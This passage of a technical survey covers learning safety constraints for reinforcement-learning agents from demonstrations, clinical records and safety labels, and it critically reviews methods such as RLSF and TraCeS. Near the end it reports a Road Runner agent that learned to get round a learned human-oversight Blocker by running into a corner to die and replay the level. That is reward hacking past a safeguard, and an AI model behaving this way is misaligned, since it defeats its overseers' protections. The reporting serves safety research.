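A learner with the wrong model of the demonstrator will confuse ability with intention. If it assumes that a driver could have stopped in 10 metres when she needed 25, it has to attribute the other 15 metres to a preference or a rule. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies the same problem for rewards and finds that none of the standard models of behaviour is robust to errors in the assumed transition dynamics or discount factor. This is a worst-case mathematical result, so a small error won't necessarily ruin the inference. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives an upper bound on how much performance a learner loses when its dynamics differ from the expert's. The bound depends on the distance between the two sets of transition probabilities.

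### Sharing one safety model between robots

A designer can also make the body an input to the constraint instead of removing it. In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a single safety filter for several two-armed robots. They argue that recognising an obstacle and deciding to avoid it is much the same for every robot, but how to avoid it depends on the robot's shape and dynamics. So their Hamilton–Jacobi value function and safety-maximising policy both take the robot's body into account.

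The filter was trained on four robots and five manipulation tasks, then tested on a fifth robot without further training. It reduced the collision rate compared with the robot's ordinary policy, and training on more robots improved generalisation. This is direct evidence of transfer to a new body. However, the fifth robot had two arms like the others, and the filter did not eliminate collisions. The filter also enforces collision avoidance, a rule its designers chose, so the experiment does not show that a rule inferred from careful behaviour would transfer as well.

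*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) argues against sharing safety limits. In its proposed system, robots share what they learn about how the world looks and what will happen next, but each keeps its own stopping distance, footprint, joint limits and steepest passable slope. The predictor receives a compressed description of the robot's body, and the safety shield receives an exact specification. In the braking example, robots can share a learned estimate of where the wall is, but it makes sense to specify stopping distance separately for each robot, because an error of a few metres can cause a crash and an engineer can usually measure the distance.

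### When the dynamics change unexpectedly

A robot's dynamics can also change while its body stays the same, for example when a road becomes wet. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, Sun, He and colleagues (2024) point out that a policy that satisfied its constraints in training may then violate them. This can happen even if the cost is correct. A policy trained with $b = 5$ brakes 10 metres from the wall, so it crashes on a wet road where $b = 2$. Sun and colleagues therefore look for a policy that still meets the constraint when the real dynamics differ from those in training.

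*Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* (2024) applies this idea to constraint inference. It finds that when the training and deployment environments differ, inferred constraints can become unreliable and lead to unsafe behaviour. Its algorithm trains the agent against an opponent policy that represents the effects of this mismatch, much as the disturbance does in the calculation of a tube. It then adjusts the constraint so that the resulting policy matches the demonstrations. Experiments in discrete and continuous environments support the approach, though Yue and colleagues describe the range of dynamics it covers as predefined and limited.

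Robustness of this kind makes the policy more cautious. If the opponent can reduce the car's braking from 5 to 2, a policy that is safe against it must start braking at 25 metres even on a dry road. The car then behaves as if it used a sluggish car's constraint. Allowing for a smaller change lets the car keep more of its speed but leaves it unprotected if the road is worse than expected.

Yue and colleagues also prove a bound on how much a change in dynamics can matter when the true constraint stays the same. They measure the difference between the old and new dynamics as an angle. The bound on the loss is proportional to the larger of two terms. The first is the squared error of the inferred cost multiplied by the squared sine of the angle. This term is zero if the dynamics are unchanged, and about eight times as large at 30 degrees as at 10. The second reflects how well the inferred cost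 works with the new reward under the old dynamics.

The theorem requires the agent to visit every safe state with at least some minimum probability, similar to the coverage Qadri and colleagues need from their expert. It also concerns how close the resulting behaviour is to optimal, and does not guarantee that a robot with weaker brakes will avoid a crash. In their grid experiments, Yue and colleagues made the same agent only slightly less reliable, a much smaller change than applying the learned cost to a robot that needs two and a half times the distance to stop.

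## Inferring safety limits from records of drivers and clinicians

Most of the demonstrators so far have been simulated robots that obeyed a rule written by their designers. Records of people at work are attractive because drivers and doctors follow many unwritten limits. But without a written limit, researchers have no true cost to compare with the inferred one. The main motorway benchmark solves this by adding artificial rules to real traffic. Research on intensive care has instead checked inferred costs indirectly against patients' survival.

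### Speed and distance on a German motorway

HighD is a dataset of vehicle movements filmed by drone on German motorways. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) divided it into 3,041 scenes. In each episode, the simulator picks a scene and gives the learner control of one car, while the surrounding cars follow their recorded paths. The learner must reach the end of the road without colliding, leaving the road or running out of time. One task adds a speed limit of 40 metres per second (144 km/h), and another adds a minimum distance of 20 metres from other cars.

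Liu and colleagues took their demonstrations from simulated drivers, not the recorded ones. They point out that nobody knows exactly which constraints human drivers obey, so recordings of them cannot show whether a learned constraint is correct. They trained the simulated drivers using PPO-Lagrangian, with the limits specified, and discarded runs that broke those limits. The benchmark therefore tests constraint inference in realistic traffic, but it doesn't show what limits German drivers observe.

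The limits were a compromise. Speed limits of 30 or 35 metres per second would have been closer to the law in most countries, but many of the recorded cars were already going faster when the scene began. At the average speed of about 30 metres per second, the recommended two-second gap is 60 metres, but even agents that knew this limit often left the road to keep to it. Liu and colleagues chose 20 metres, which is only two-thirds of a second at that speed. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the limits arbitrary and notes that even an expert agent trained with them cannot reduce its cost to zero.

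Liu and colleagues measured the share of runs in which a policy broke the limit, and the reward it collected before the first violation. A brief violation therefore counts as much as speeding for the whole run. They compared a new variational method with the 2021 inverse method, a GAIL variant and a classifier. The new method learns a probability distribution over each action's safety rating instead of a single value. The policy must satisfy constraints drawn from this distribution, so it becomes more cautious where the demonstrations provide little evidence.

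| Method | Runs that broke the speed limit | Reward, speed task | Runs that broke the distance limit | Reward, distance task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL variant | 14% | −19.3 | 19% | −17.0 |
| Classifier | 33% | −0.3 | 33% | 3.8 |
| 2021 inverse method | 31% | 1.0 | 41% | 2.2 |
| Variational method | 24% | −0.9 | 31% | 4.6 |

The variational method broke both limits significantly less often than the 2021 method, but still did so in a quarter to a third of runs. The GAIL variant had the fewest violations but left the road much more often, which probably ended many runs before it could break the limit. The rewards of the other three methods had standard deviations of 10 to 12, so the differences between them mean little. None of the methods reliably prevented collisions.

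These scores measure the policy and do not show where the learned constraint lies. On small grids, where Liu and colleagues could compare the inferred constraints with the true ones, most inferred constraints forbade too much, even when the policy closely matched the expert's. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a method with an adjustable confidence level had fewer violations and higher rewards on the motorway tasks. The paper describes its data as human driving, but they were prepared in the same way as the benchmark's.

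### Learning a dose limit from intensive-care records

*Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024) learns directly from treatment records in MIMIC-III, an intensive-care database. It studies sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Very high vasopressor doses and sudden changes in dose can be dangerous.

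The researchers divided each patient's first 72 hours into four-hour steps. The state contained 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, and the action was the amount of fluid and the highest vasopressor dose given in that step. The nominal reward was based on the SOFA score, a measure of organ failure, and fell when the score was high or rising. They trained on data from 14,313 patients and validated on another 6,275.

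Typical vasopressor doses are 0.1 to 0.2 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, and studies associate doses above 0.75 with higher mortality. The doctors exceeded 0.75 in 2.27% of cases. A policy trained with DDPG, a standard algorithm, and no safety term exceeded it in 7.44%. The policy also changed the dose by more than 0.75 between steps in 21% of cases, compared with 2.45% for the doctors.

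To learn a cost, Fang and colleagues needed examples of unsafe treatment, but they could not try a reckless policy on patients. Instead, they trained a model on the records to generate treatments, patient states and rewards, given a target for the total future reward. They then set the target unusually high, assuming that a policy pursuing too much reward will break the rules, and labelled all the resulting ten-step courses of treatment as violations.

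A second network, the Constraint Transformer, learned to assign low costs to the real records and high costs to the generated ones. Its cost for a course of treatment $\tau$ is

$$C(\tau) = \sum_t w_t\, c_t .$$

Here $c_t$ is a cost based on the patient's history up to step $t$, and the weight $w_t$ reflects how important that step was. The cost uses the history because doctors may treat two patients with the same current measurements differently if their earlier treatment differed.

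The violation labels are crude because most of the generated actions were within the normal range and only some were inappropriate for the patient. Many supposed violations are therefore probably mostly ordinary treatment. In the generated records, gender and readmission values were also valid only 60% to 70% of the time, compared with over 99% for most other values. A network could learn to recognise these artificial flaws instead of dangerous treatment.

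Fang and colleagues used the learned cost to train a policy with the constrained decision transformer, an algorithm that learns from fixed records. The policy never recommended a vasopressor dose above 0.11 or a change in dose above 0.10. A policy trained with a handwritten cost, which penalised doses above 1 and large fluid volumes, gave essentially no vasopressor. The learned cost was less restrictive, but 0.11 is still near the bottom of the typical range. Such a low maximum is hard to reconcile with the aim of adapting the limit to each patient, since doctors gave more than 0.9 in 1.7% of cases.

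### Judging a treatment policy without treating patients

The researchers could not test their policy on patients, so they checked whether patients whose treatment resembled its recommendations were more likely to have survived. They took equal numbers of survivors and non-survivors and ranked them by the difference between the recommended and actual doses. They scored the policy by the share of survivors in the half with the smaller differences. A policy whose recommendations were unrelated to survival would score about 50%.

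For fluid and vasopressor doses combined, DDPG scored 51.15% and the policy with the learned cost scored 60.00%. But the same transformer algorithm with no cost scored 58.90%, so the learned cost accounts for about 1 of the 8.85 points gained, which is less than the variation between repetitions. The learned cost raised the score more with three other algorithms, by 3 to 5 points, although a cost written by GPT-4 did better with one of them.

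The score also favours low doses, whether or not they are safe. Doctors tend to give the most vasopressor to the sickest patients, who are also the most likely to die. Suppose every survivor had received a dose of 0.05 and every patient who died had received 0.8. A policy that recommended 0.05 to everyone would score 100%, even if more of the sickest patients would have died on the lower dose.

Severity of illness may also explain why mortality rose with the inferred cost. Fang and colleagues take this relationship as evidence that the cost reflects the quality of medical decisions. But the cost also rose with the SOFA score and with lactate, another sign of severe sepsis, so a network that only measured how ill the patient was could produce the same relationship.

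Two estimates of the policy's total reward conflict. The policy ranked first out of ten under weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded treatments that the policy would probably have chosen. It ranked last under the doubly robust method, which combines reweighting with a learned prediction of reward. Its score under that method was −3.08, compared with −1.55 for a policy that gave no drugs.

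The policy's reported dosing error is also hard to reconcile with its reported maximum dose of 0.11. Its root-mean-square difference from the doctors' vasopressor doses was 1.13, the largest of the ten, compared with 0.32 for giving no drugs. If all of the policy's doses were between 0 and 0.11, its error could not exceed 0.43 for the same patients and units. Fang and colleagues attribute the large error to the policy's caution, which cannot explain a number that high. The two figures must therefore differ in their units, patients or policy, or one of them is wrong.

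The second experiment used the same database to choose ventilator settings. Weighted importance sampling estimated the value of the policy with the learned cost at 0.86, but estimated 1.01 for a policy that always chose the highest pressure and oxygen settings. This is a good reason not to treat a high estimate as evidence of safety.

### Why an action may be rare

Real records cover conditions that a designer might not think to simulate. However, an action may be rare in them because it is unsafe, because few situations call for it, or because it is not the local custom. The doctors rarely gave vasopressor doses above 0.75, but that may partly reflect how few patients were in severe shock. To distinguish between these reasons, a learner must compare patients with similar needs, so the records must describe those needs in enough detail to match patients.

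Doctors also respond to facts and goals that may be missing from the data. For example, they often choose a target blood pressure and give vasopressors until the patient reaches it. Fang and colleagues tested whether their cost reflected hidden variables, using mean arterial pressure and an early-warning score called NEWS2. The cost rose when either was abnormal. But mean arterial pressure was an input to the model, and NEWS2 is calculated largely from vital signs that were also inputs, so the test gives little evidence that the cost reflects facts missing from the data.

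People may also want different things. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, give the example of cancer patients. Some accept severe side effects to live longer, while others prefer milder treatment and a better quality of life. A learner that assumes everyone wants to live as long as possible could mistake the preference for milder treatment for a medical limit. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption, that doctors maximise the reward and respect every constraint, may be unrealistic.

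### Demonstrators who sometimes break the rule

Human records also contain violations. Liu and colleagues imitated this by adding random actions to simulated robots' demonstrations, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories broke the rule. The learned policies also broke the rule more often. The 2021 inverse method was the most robust, but its performance dropped significantly at 80%. Hugessen and colleagues found almost no violations in a similar test, so the results seem to depend heavily on the implementation. Random lapses may be easier to handle than human ones. If a driver speeds whenever she is late, a learner may conclude that speeding is allowed in those conditions.

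Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, allow for some violations by inferring a soft constraint. Like the game from Kim and colleagues, their algorithm alternates between training a policy and changing the cost. Each new cost solves

$$\max_c\ J(\pi_{\text{mix}}, c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi_E, c) \le d .$$

Here $\pi_{\text{mix}}$ is a mixture of the policies trained so far. The new cost should be high for the learner's behaviour while keeping the expert's average cost within the budget. Suppose 20 recorded trips contain 10 seconds in total of driving too close to the car in front. At a cost of 1 per second, the average is 0.5 per trip, so a budget of 1 lets the algorithm treat this behaviour as unsafe even though the expert sometimes does it. A hard constraint consistent with the same trips would have to allow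 the close driving.

On highD, the algorithm learned a following gap of about 3 to 4.5 seconds, which is 90 to 135 metres at 30 metres per second. The 2021 inverse method and a GAIL variant assigned high costs to more of the states in the expert data than this algorithm did. A gap that grows with speed is plausible, but there is no known true limit to check it against. Drivers may keep a long gap because the road is empty, so the usual gap can be much larger than the smallest safe one. Gaurav and colleagues expect that if the demonstrations are poor, their method will learn a different constraint that makes those demonstrations look optimal.

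### Separating preferences from shared rules

Multi-objective constraint inference, the method that Shah and colleagues propose, assumes that the demonstrators share the same rules but fall into $K$ types with different preferences. It learns the rewards as well as the constraint, and nobody has to label which type produced which trajectory. Its model gives a trajectory $\tau$ the probability

$$P(\tau) = \begin{cases} \displaystyle\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\, \frac{e^{R_k(\tau)}}{Z_k(C)} & \text{if } \tau \text{ avoids every state in } C, \\[3mm] 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

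This is a weighted average of Scobee and Sastry's model over the types, with $\beta = 1$. The weight $p_k$ is the share of demonstrations from type $k$, and $R_k$ is that type's reward.

The algorithm first estimates how likely each trajectory is to belong to each type. For example, if two types are equally common and the first is nine times as likely as the other to take a certain route, a demonstration of that route has a 90% chance of coming from the first type. The algorithm then adjusts each type's preferences, giving more weight to the trajectories that probably belong to that type. Finally, it adds forbidden states one at a time, much as Scobee and Sastry's algorithm does. It repeats these steps several times.

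Shah and colleagues tested the method on small grids containing grass, rocks and forbidden water. They generated ten trajectories from a simulated expert that preferred grass and ten from one that preferred rocks. The method marked the water as forbidden, but also marked some safe cells that neither expert had visited. On a 5-by-5 grid, the mean squared error of its constraint was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for an older maximum-likelihood method and 0.36 for the 2021 inverse method.

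Separating the two types of expert does not seem to explain most of this advantage. The algorithm's average error over 50 datasets was 0.0267 when run with only one type and 0.0233 with two, a small difference given standard deviations of more than 0.03. Learning the reward from the demonstrations may have helped more, but the experiment does not isolate that effect.

The method would also struggle with real traffic or hospital records. The user must know the number of types in advance, and the method infers only hard constraints. As in Scobee and Sastry's method, a single violation in the data can prevent it from inferring a rule. Shah and colleagues leave healthcare applications to future work.

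### Another road or another hospital

The motorway and hospital experiments do not test the claim, made in the 2024 survey by Liu and colleagues, that learned constraints can generalise across environments. The benchmark used the same collection of motorway scenes for the demonstrations and for training the policies. Gaurav and colleagues also used exiD, a set of recordings of lane changes on German motorways, but treated it as a separate learning task and did not reuse the constraint from highD. Fang and colleagues trained and evaluated their policies on patients from one database and report no test on another hospital or population.

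Such a test would help separate medical limits from local habits. Doctors at another hospital might start vasopressors earlier or aim for a higher blood pressure. If the inferred cost marked their routine treatment as unsafe even though similar patients did equally well, it would probably reflect the first hospital's habits.

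## Learning costs from runs labelled safe or unsafe

A cost inferred from traffic or hospital records depends on a guess about why people avoided something. An evaluator who labels dangerous behaviour directly removes much of this guesswork, and doesn't need to be good at the task. Someone who can't steer a four-legged robot can still see it knock over a vase. But labelling every step of every run takes too long, and a single label for a whole run leaves the problem of working out which step was at fault, known as credit assignment.

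In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) propose Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF). The agent trains in rounds. After each round, an evaluator watches some of its runs, split into equal-length segments, and labels each segment safe or unsafe. A network learns a cost from the labels, and PPO-Lagrangian uses that cost to improve the policy before the next round. The method assumes that the designer knows the cost budget and that every action in a given state is either safe (cost 0) or unsafe (cost 1).

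The evaluator must label a segment unsafe if any step in it is unsafe. Chirra and colleagues also considered basing the label on the number of unsafe steps or leaving it to the evaluator's judgement, but they expected both to give less consistent labels.

### From segment labels to step costs

Let $p(s,a)$ be the network's estimate of the probability that action $a$ is safe in state $s$. A segment is safe only if all its steps are, so its estimated probability of being safe is a product:

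$$P(\text{segment is safe}) = \prod_{t=i}^{j} p(s_t, a_t).$$

The exact likelihood loss is the negative logarithm of this product for a safe segment, and of one minus the product for an unsafe segment. This works badly when segments are long. If the network gives every step in a 500-step segment a 90% chance of being safe, the product is about $10^{-23}$. An unsafe label then agrees almost perfectly with the prediction, so it barely changes the network, even if the network has not identified the dangerous step. A safe label has a predicted probability near zero, so it causes a very large change. When Chirra and colleagues tried a few training steps with this loss on whole-run labels, the gradients were large at first and then quickly vanished or exploded.

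Their substitute loss replaces $1 - \prod p$ with $\prod (1 - p)$, which amounts to treating every step in an unsafe segment as unsafe. The logarithm turns both products into sums:

$$L = -\sum_{\text{safe segments}} \sum_t \log p(s_t,a_t)\; - \sum_{\text{unsafe segments}} \sum_t \log\big(1 - p(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

This is ordinary classification in which each step takes its segment's label. Many of these labels are wrong, but if the evaluator makes no mistakes, the only errors are safe steps labelled unsafe because they come from an unsafe segment.

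Chirra and colleagues prove that the substitute loss is never smaller than the exact one, so reducing it also limits the exact loss. However, a perfectly accurate cost function, which has an exact loss of zero, has an infinite substitute loss if any unsafe segment contains a safe step. Minimising the substitute loss therefore doesn't generally recover the true probabilities. The method works only if safe states also appear often enough in safe segments.

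### When a safe state gets a cost

If the network can fit the labels freely, its best score for a state-action pair is the share of that pair's appearances that fall in safe segments:

$$p^*(s,a) = \frac{d_g(s,a)}{d_g(s,a) + d_b(s,a)}.$$

Here $d_g$ and $d_b$ measure how often the pair appears in safe and unsafe segments, respectively. RLSF assigns a cost of 1 if the score is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

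Suppose the agent drives through a harmless doorway once in each of 80 segments, of which 30 are safe and 50 are unsafe because of collisions elsewhere. Driving through the doorway scores $30/80 = 0.375$, so RLSF wrongly assigns it a cost. Shorter segments would help if, for example, 40 of the 50 collisions happened long after the doorway, because cutting the segments could put the doorway and the collision in separate pieces. The doorway would then appear in 70 safe segments and 10 unsafe ones, and its score would rise to 0.875. More data helps only if the agent also becomes safer. When the labels cover whole runs, the score of a state that every run visits is the share of runs that are safe, so RLSF will assign it a cost as long as most of the labelled runs are unsafe.

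Under the same assumptions, an unsafe pair is never mistaken for a safe one. An unsafe step makes its whole segment unsafe, so an unsafe pair never appears in a safe segment and always scores 0. The inferred cost is therefore never lower than the true cost, so a policy that stays within the budget under the inferred cost also stays within it under the true cost.

This guarantee requires feedback on every state-action pair that the policy might visit. For a pair that appears in no labelled segment, the formula gives zero divided by zero. A neural network will still produce a score by generalising from other states, and it may give a dangerous state a low cost. The guarantee also requires that the evaluator never overlook danger. If a dangerous pair appears in 80 segments and the evaluator overlooks the danger in 45 of them, the pair gets a score of 0.56 and a cost of zero.

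Training is also more likely to correct a cost that is too low than one that is too high. If RLSF sets the cost of a dangerous state too low, the agent goes there and the evaluator can label the result. But the agent stays away from a safe state whose cost is too high, so no new labels arrive to lower it. Chirra and colleagues suggest this is one reason policies became too cautious when the researchers kept only about two rounds of old feedback. Discarding the older labels also let the network forget what it had learned from them.

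They tried to reduce the caution by adding a constant to the budget. On one task, where a car-like robot drives around a circle between two boundaries, larger additions improved performance. However, the safety guarantee holds only if the addition is no larger than the total amount by which the learned cost exceeds the true cost, which nobody can measure without knowing the true cost.

### Choosing which runs to label

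RLSF saves the evaluator's time by showing them only runs with enough unfamiliar behaviour. It gives each state a short code by multiplying the state by a fixed random matrix and recording whether each resulting number is positive or negative. States whose vectors point in similar directions usually get the same code. A state is novel if its code has not appeared in any labelled run, and the evaluator sees every run with at least a set number of novel states.

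The network is most likely to be wrong about new states, and Chirra and colleagues confirmed that its predictions were less accurate on new runs than on familiar ones. Asking about runs with new states also reduces the number of questions over time without a schedule, because the agent produces fewer new states as its policy settles. In one comparison, this rule asked about roughly 1,950 runs and beat both random selection and selection by the network's own uncertainty, although those methods could ask about 2,000 runs.

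The rule can miss some differences that matter for safety. Multiplying every number in a state by the same amount doesn't change its code, so two states can share a code even if the speeds and distances in one are twice those in the other.

### Benchmarks and driving tests

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on eleven benchmark tasks. Seven had hard constraints on position or speed. The other four had soft constraints, and the robot had to reach goals or push a box among obstacles. The table shows eight of the tasks, giving the return and then the safety measure for each result. The safety measure is the share of steps that broke the constraint in tasks with hard constraints, and the average cost in tasks with soft ones. The true-cost figures are from the best of several training runs, while the RLSF figures are averages over six, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to RLSF.

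| Task (budget) | What the evaluator labelled | PPO-Lagrangian with true cost | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle (0) | Whole runs | 45.3 / 0.4% | 36.4 / 1.9% |
| Car Circle (0) | Whole runs | 14.3 / 0.8% | 9.4 / 0.5% |
| HalfCheetah speed limit (0) | Whole runs | 2,787 / 0.4% | 2,113 / 0.06% |
| Walker speed limit (0) | Whole runs | 2,947 / 0.2% | 2,783 / 0.05% |
| Point Goal (40) | Single steps | 26.2 / 34.2 | 24.7 / 35.1 |
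| Car Goal (40) | Single steps | 27.4 / 41.7 | 24.3 / 41.3 |
| Point Push (35) | Single steps | 6.0 / 26.1 | 2.7 / 30.5 |
| Car Push (35) | Single steps | 3.1 / 20.5 | 1.5 / 27.7 |

Chirra and colleagues report that RLSF came within about 80% of the best return achieved with the true cost on seven of the eleven tasks. Two alternative methods, which imitated runs labelled good and avoided those labelled bad, were much less reliable, even though they received a label for every run, around ten times as many labels as RLSF. When a simulated swimming robot had to stay behind a line, it broke the rule on 93% of steps with one of these methods and 13% with the other, compared with 0.01% with RLSF.

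On the Walker task, about 4,170 labels, one for each 1,000-step run, were enough to train a policy nearly as good as one trained with the true cost. Whole-run labels did not work on the Goal and Push tasks. The robot touches small obstacles for only a few steps, so a long unsafe segment consists almost entirely of safe steps, and the learned cost penalised these heavily enough to ruin performance. Chirra and colleagues therefore labelled every step. In Point Goal, the evaluator labelled 7,892 runs of 1,000 steps each, which required about 7.9 million labels.

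In all the RLSF experiments, a script that used the true cost supplied the labels, rather than a person. The results therefore show how well RLSF works with an evaluator that never tires or makes a mistake. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback is often noisy and recommend tests with people.

The driving tests also needed a label for every step. The car had to get past a blocked road, change lanes, and overtake a slower car on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic. The hidden cost covered speeding, leaving the road, driving backwards and getting too close to other vehicles. An untrained driver broke these rules so often that almost any longer segment would have been unsafe. A learner needs safe segments for comparison to find the dangerous steps. With step labels, RLSF was about as safe as PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost and broke the rules far less often than plain PPO.

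### Moving the cost from Point to Doggo

Chirra and colleagues then reused the costs learned from Point, the simple wheeled robot, to train Doggo, the quadruped. They kept the costs fixed and collected no new feedback. The Circle and Goal tasks stayed the same, so only the robot's body and the way it moved changed. The table shows averages over three training runs, with standard errors.

| Task | Measure | Doggo with the true cost | Doggo with Point's inferred cost |
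|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Return | 2.69 ± 0.24 | 2.00 ± 0.27 |
| Circle | Steps that broke the rule | 0.63% ± 0.09 | 0.18% ± 0.05 |
| Goal | Return | 1.45 ± 0.06 | 1.20 ± 0.26 |
| Goal | Cost (budget 40) | 40.9 ± 4.8 | 37.3 ± 6.8 |

The transfer worked because the researchers left the robot's own acceleration and velocity out of the cost network's input. They kept only the readings that locate goals, boundaries and obstacles, which mean much the same thing for both robots. As in Anwar and colleagues' transfer from Ant to Point, the researchers knew in advance which features the rule depended on.

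Doggo's return was lower with the inferred cost than with the true cost, by about a quarter in Circle and a sixth in Goal. In Circle it also broke the rule less often, as it should if the inferred cost penalises too heavily, though three runs are too few to be sure. The larger weakness is that Doggo barely did the Goal task under either cost, which makes it a poor test of how well a cost guides skilled behaviour. With the true cost, its return there was 1.45, compared with 26.2 for Point. The results also don't include a Doggo trained with no cost, which would show how much the inferred cost restrained it.

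The two tasks also test different things, because the evaluator labelled segments of different lengths. In Goal, it labelled single steps, so the cost network mainly had to recognise a collision from sensor readings. The collisions form the failure set, which is largely independent of how the robot moves. In Circle, it labelled whole runs of 500 steps. A state from which Point could no longer avoid crossing the boundary would appear only in unsafe runs, provided the crossing happened before the run ended, so the ideal RLSF solution would assign it a cost too. Longer segments therefore move the inferred cost from the failure set towards the backward reachable tube of the robot that supplied the runs. Leaving out velocity limits this effect, because the cost then can't depend on speed. Chirra and colleagues do not vary the segment length in their transfer test, but doing so would be useful,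 since short segments should give a cost that depends less on the robot's body.

### When the budget is unknown too

RLSF must be given the acceptable level of cost. *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) drops this requirement. In its setting, a run is safe if its total true cost is within a hidden budget. The learner receives one label per run and is not given the cost, the budget or the number of constraints. A run with a few brief violations can therefore count as safe, whereas RLSF would require an unsafe label.

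They first tried to estimate a budget and a cost for each step, then compare each run's total cost with the budget. But many combinations fit the labels equally well, because adding the same amount to the budget and to every run's total cost leaves the labels unchanged. Policies trained this way exceeded the true budget on several tasks, in one case with an average cost of 284 against a budget of 25.

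Their main method, TraCeS, instead estimates the probability that a run is still safe after each step. The score for step $t$ is the factor by which that probability changes:

$$q_t = \frac{P(\text{safe up to step } t)}{P(\text{safe up to step } t-1)}, \qquad P(\text{run is safe}) = \prod_t q_t .$$

Suppose the estimate is 0.95 before a collision and 0.19 after it. The collision's score is 0.19/0.95 = 0.2, and its inferred cost, $-\log q_t$, is about 1.61. A step that doesn't change the estimate has a score of 1 and a cost of zero. Scores can't exceed 1, so later good behaviour can't raise the estimate.

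TraCeS also fits a product of scores to whole-run labels, a kind of loss that Chirra and colleagues found unstable. It works in TraCeS, possibly because the network outputs the logarithm of each score directly and because Low and Kumar first train it to about 95% accuracy on an existing collection of runs labelled by a script.

For policy training, Low and Kumar require at least 90% of runs to be safe. They approximate this by limiting the expected sum of the inferred costs to $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.105. A standard inequality shows that a policy within this limit also meets the 90% requirement if the probability estimates are correct. However, the algorithm discounts later costs, so a policy can keep the discounted sum within the limit while the undiscounted sum exceeds it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the cost of a drop in safety at step 200 is reduced to 13% of its full value.

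TraCeS kept the true cost, averaged over eight training runs, below 25 on all twelve simulated tasks. Low and Kumar compared it with RLSF on eight of the tasks, giving RLSF the budget and the same initial training data. The table shows four of those eight tasks, with average reward followed by average cost.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian with true cost | RLSF | TraCeS | Labelled runs, RLSF | Labelled runs, TraCeS |
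|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 46.6 / 21.5 | 41.9 / 1.6 | 43.2 / 16.2 | 3,244 | 5,830 |
| Car Circle | 18.3 / 23.5 | 14.3 / 33.8 | 17.4 / 11.3 | 7,479 | 4,005 |
| Ant speed limit | 3,313 / 14.4 | 2,221 / 5.8 | 2,885 / 19.5 | 9,036 | 4,657 |
| Walker speed limit | 2,682 / 10.3 | 2,798 / 0.3 | 2,211 / 24.1 | 15,227 | 5,735 |

RLSF often used very little of its cost budget, as expected of a method that overestimates costs. On Ant, this greatly reduced its reward. On Walker, however, RLSF earned more reward than TraCeS and almost never broke the speed limit. TraCeS used fewer labels on six of the eight tasks. It requests a label for a run only if its own estimate for that run is uncertain, and labelling every run instead made no significant difference to the policies.

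More importantly, Low and Kumar found that the inferred cost differed from the true cost in its timing, usually peaking just after a run's total reached 25 violations. Long stretches without violations correctly received little cost, but the inferred cost was lower for the first 24 violations than for the one that used up the budget. This fits the labels, since a run with 24 violations was still labelled safe. As a result, the same collision can receive a low cost early in a run and a high cost later, so the policy needs a summary of the run so far as an extra input.

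Such a cost should be harder to reuse than one from RLSF. If a designer later wants a budget of 10, the learned scores still place most of the cost on the twenty-fifth violation, and the original labels contain no information about the new limit. RLSF's cost applies to individual actions, so the designer can keep it and change the budget.

### Interventions as labels

People who supervise robots already produce safety labels whenever they step in. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes emergency stops as implicit feedback because they are a side effect of normal supervision. *LaND* (2020) uses such interventions to teach a mobile robot to navigate. It learns from data the testers were already recording, namely the robot's sensor readings and commands, and whether a human overseer had switched off the autonomous mode.

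In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) used interventions both to prevent accidents during training and to label them. A person watched an agent play a slowed-down Atari game and replaced any action that would have been catastrophic with a safe one. The agent received a penalty for the attempt. After about four hours, a network called the Blocker learned to imitate the person's decisions from the recorded actions and took over for the rest of the training.

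In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was the agent shooting its own barriers. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, and the agents still played well. In Road Runner, where the agent had to avoid losing a life on the first level, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

Saunders and colleagues also tested the penalty without the Blocker. These agents kept causing occasional catastrophes, even when the penalty was larger than anything they could gain from one. In Pong, the probability of a catastrophic action still fluctuated after the agent had mastered the game, sometimes reaching 0.3. The researchers concluded that the agent kept forgetting how bad the catastrophe was because it rarely experienced one. Forgetting can therefore also make a policy fail even when the cost is right.

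The Pong Blocker also worked on agents that had not supplied its training data. These included agents with other network designs, one with a different learning algorithm, and one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden area. The Blocker stopped every catastrophe, and all the agents mastered the game. This is good evidence that safety labels collected from some agents can be used to protect others, though the game, its controls and the forbidden area stayed the same.

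Such reuse can fail even with the original agent, as it did in Road Runner. The agent could score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top of the screen into a corner and wait there for the Coyote. The Blocker's training data probably contained nothing like this, and deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the network, and the average death rate fell by a factor of 20. Training for reward pushes a policy towards states where the inferred cost is wrongly low, so the agent can learn to exploit repeatedly a small error that looks harmless on recorded data.

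Human time is the main obstacle to using this method more widely. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

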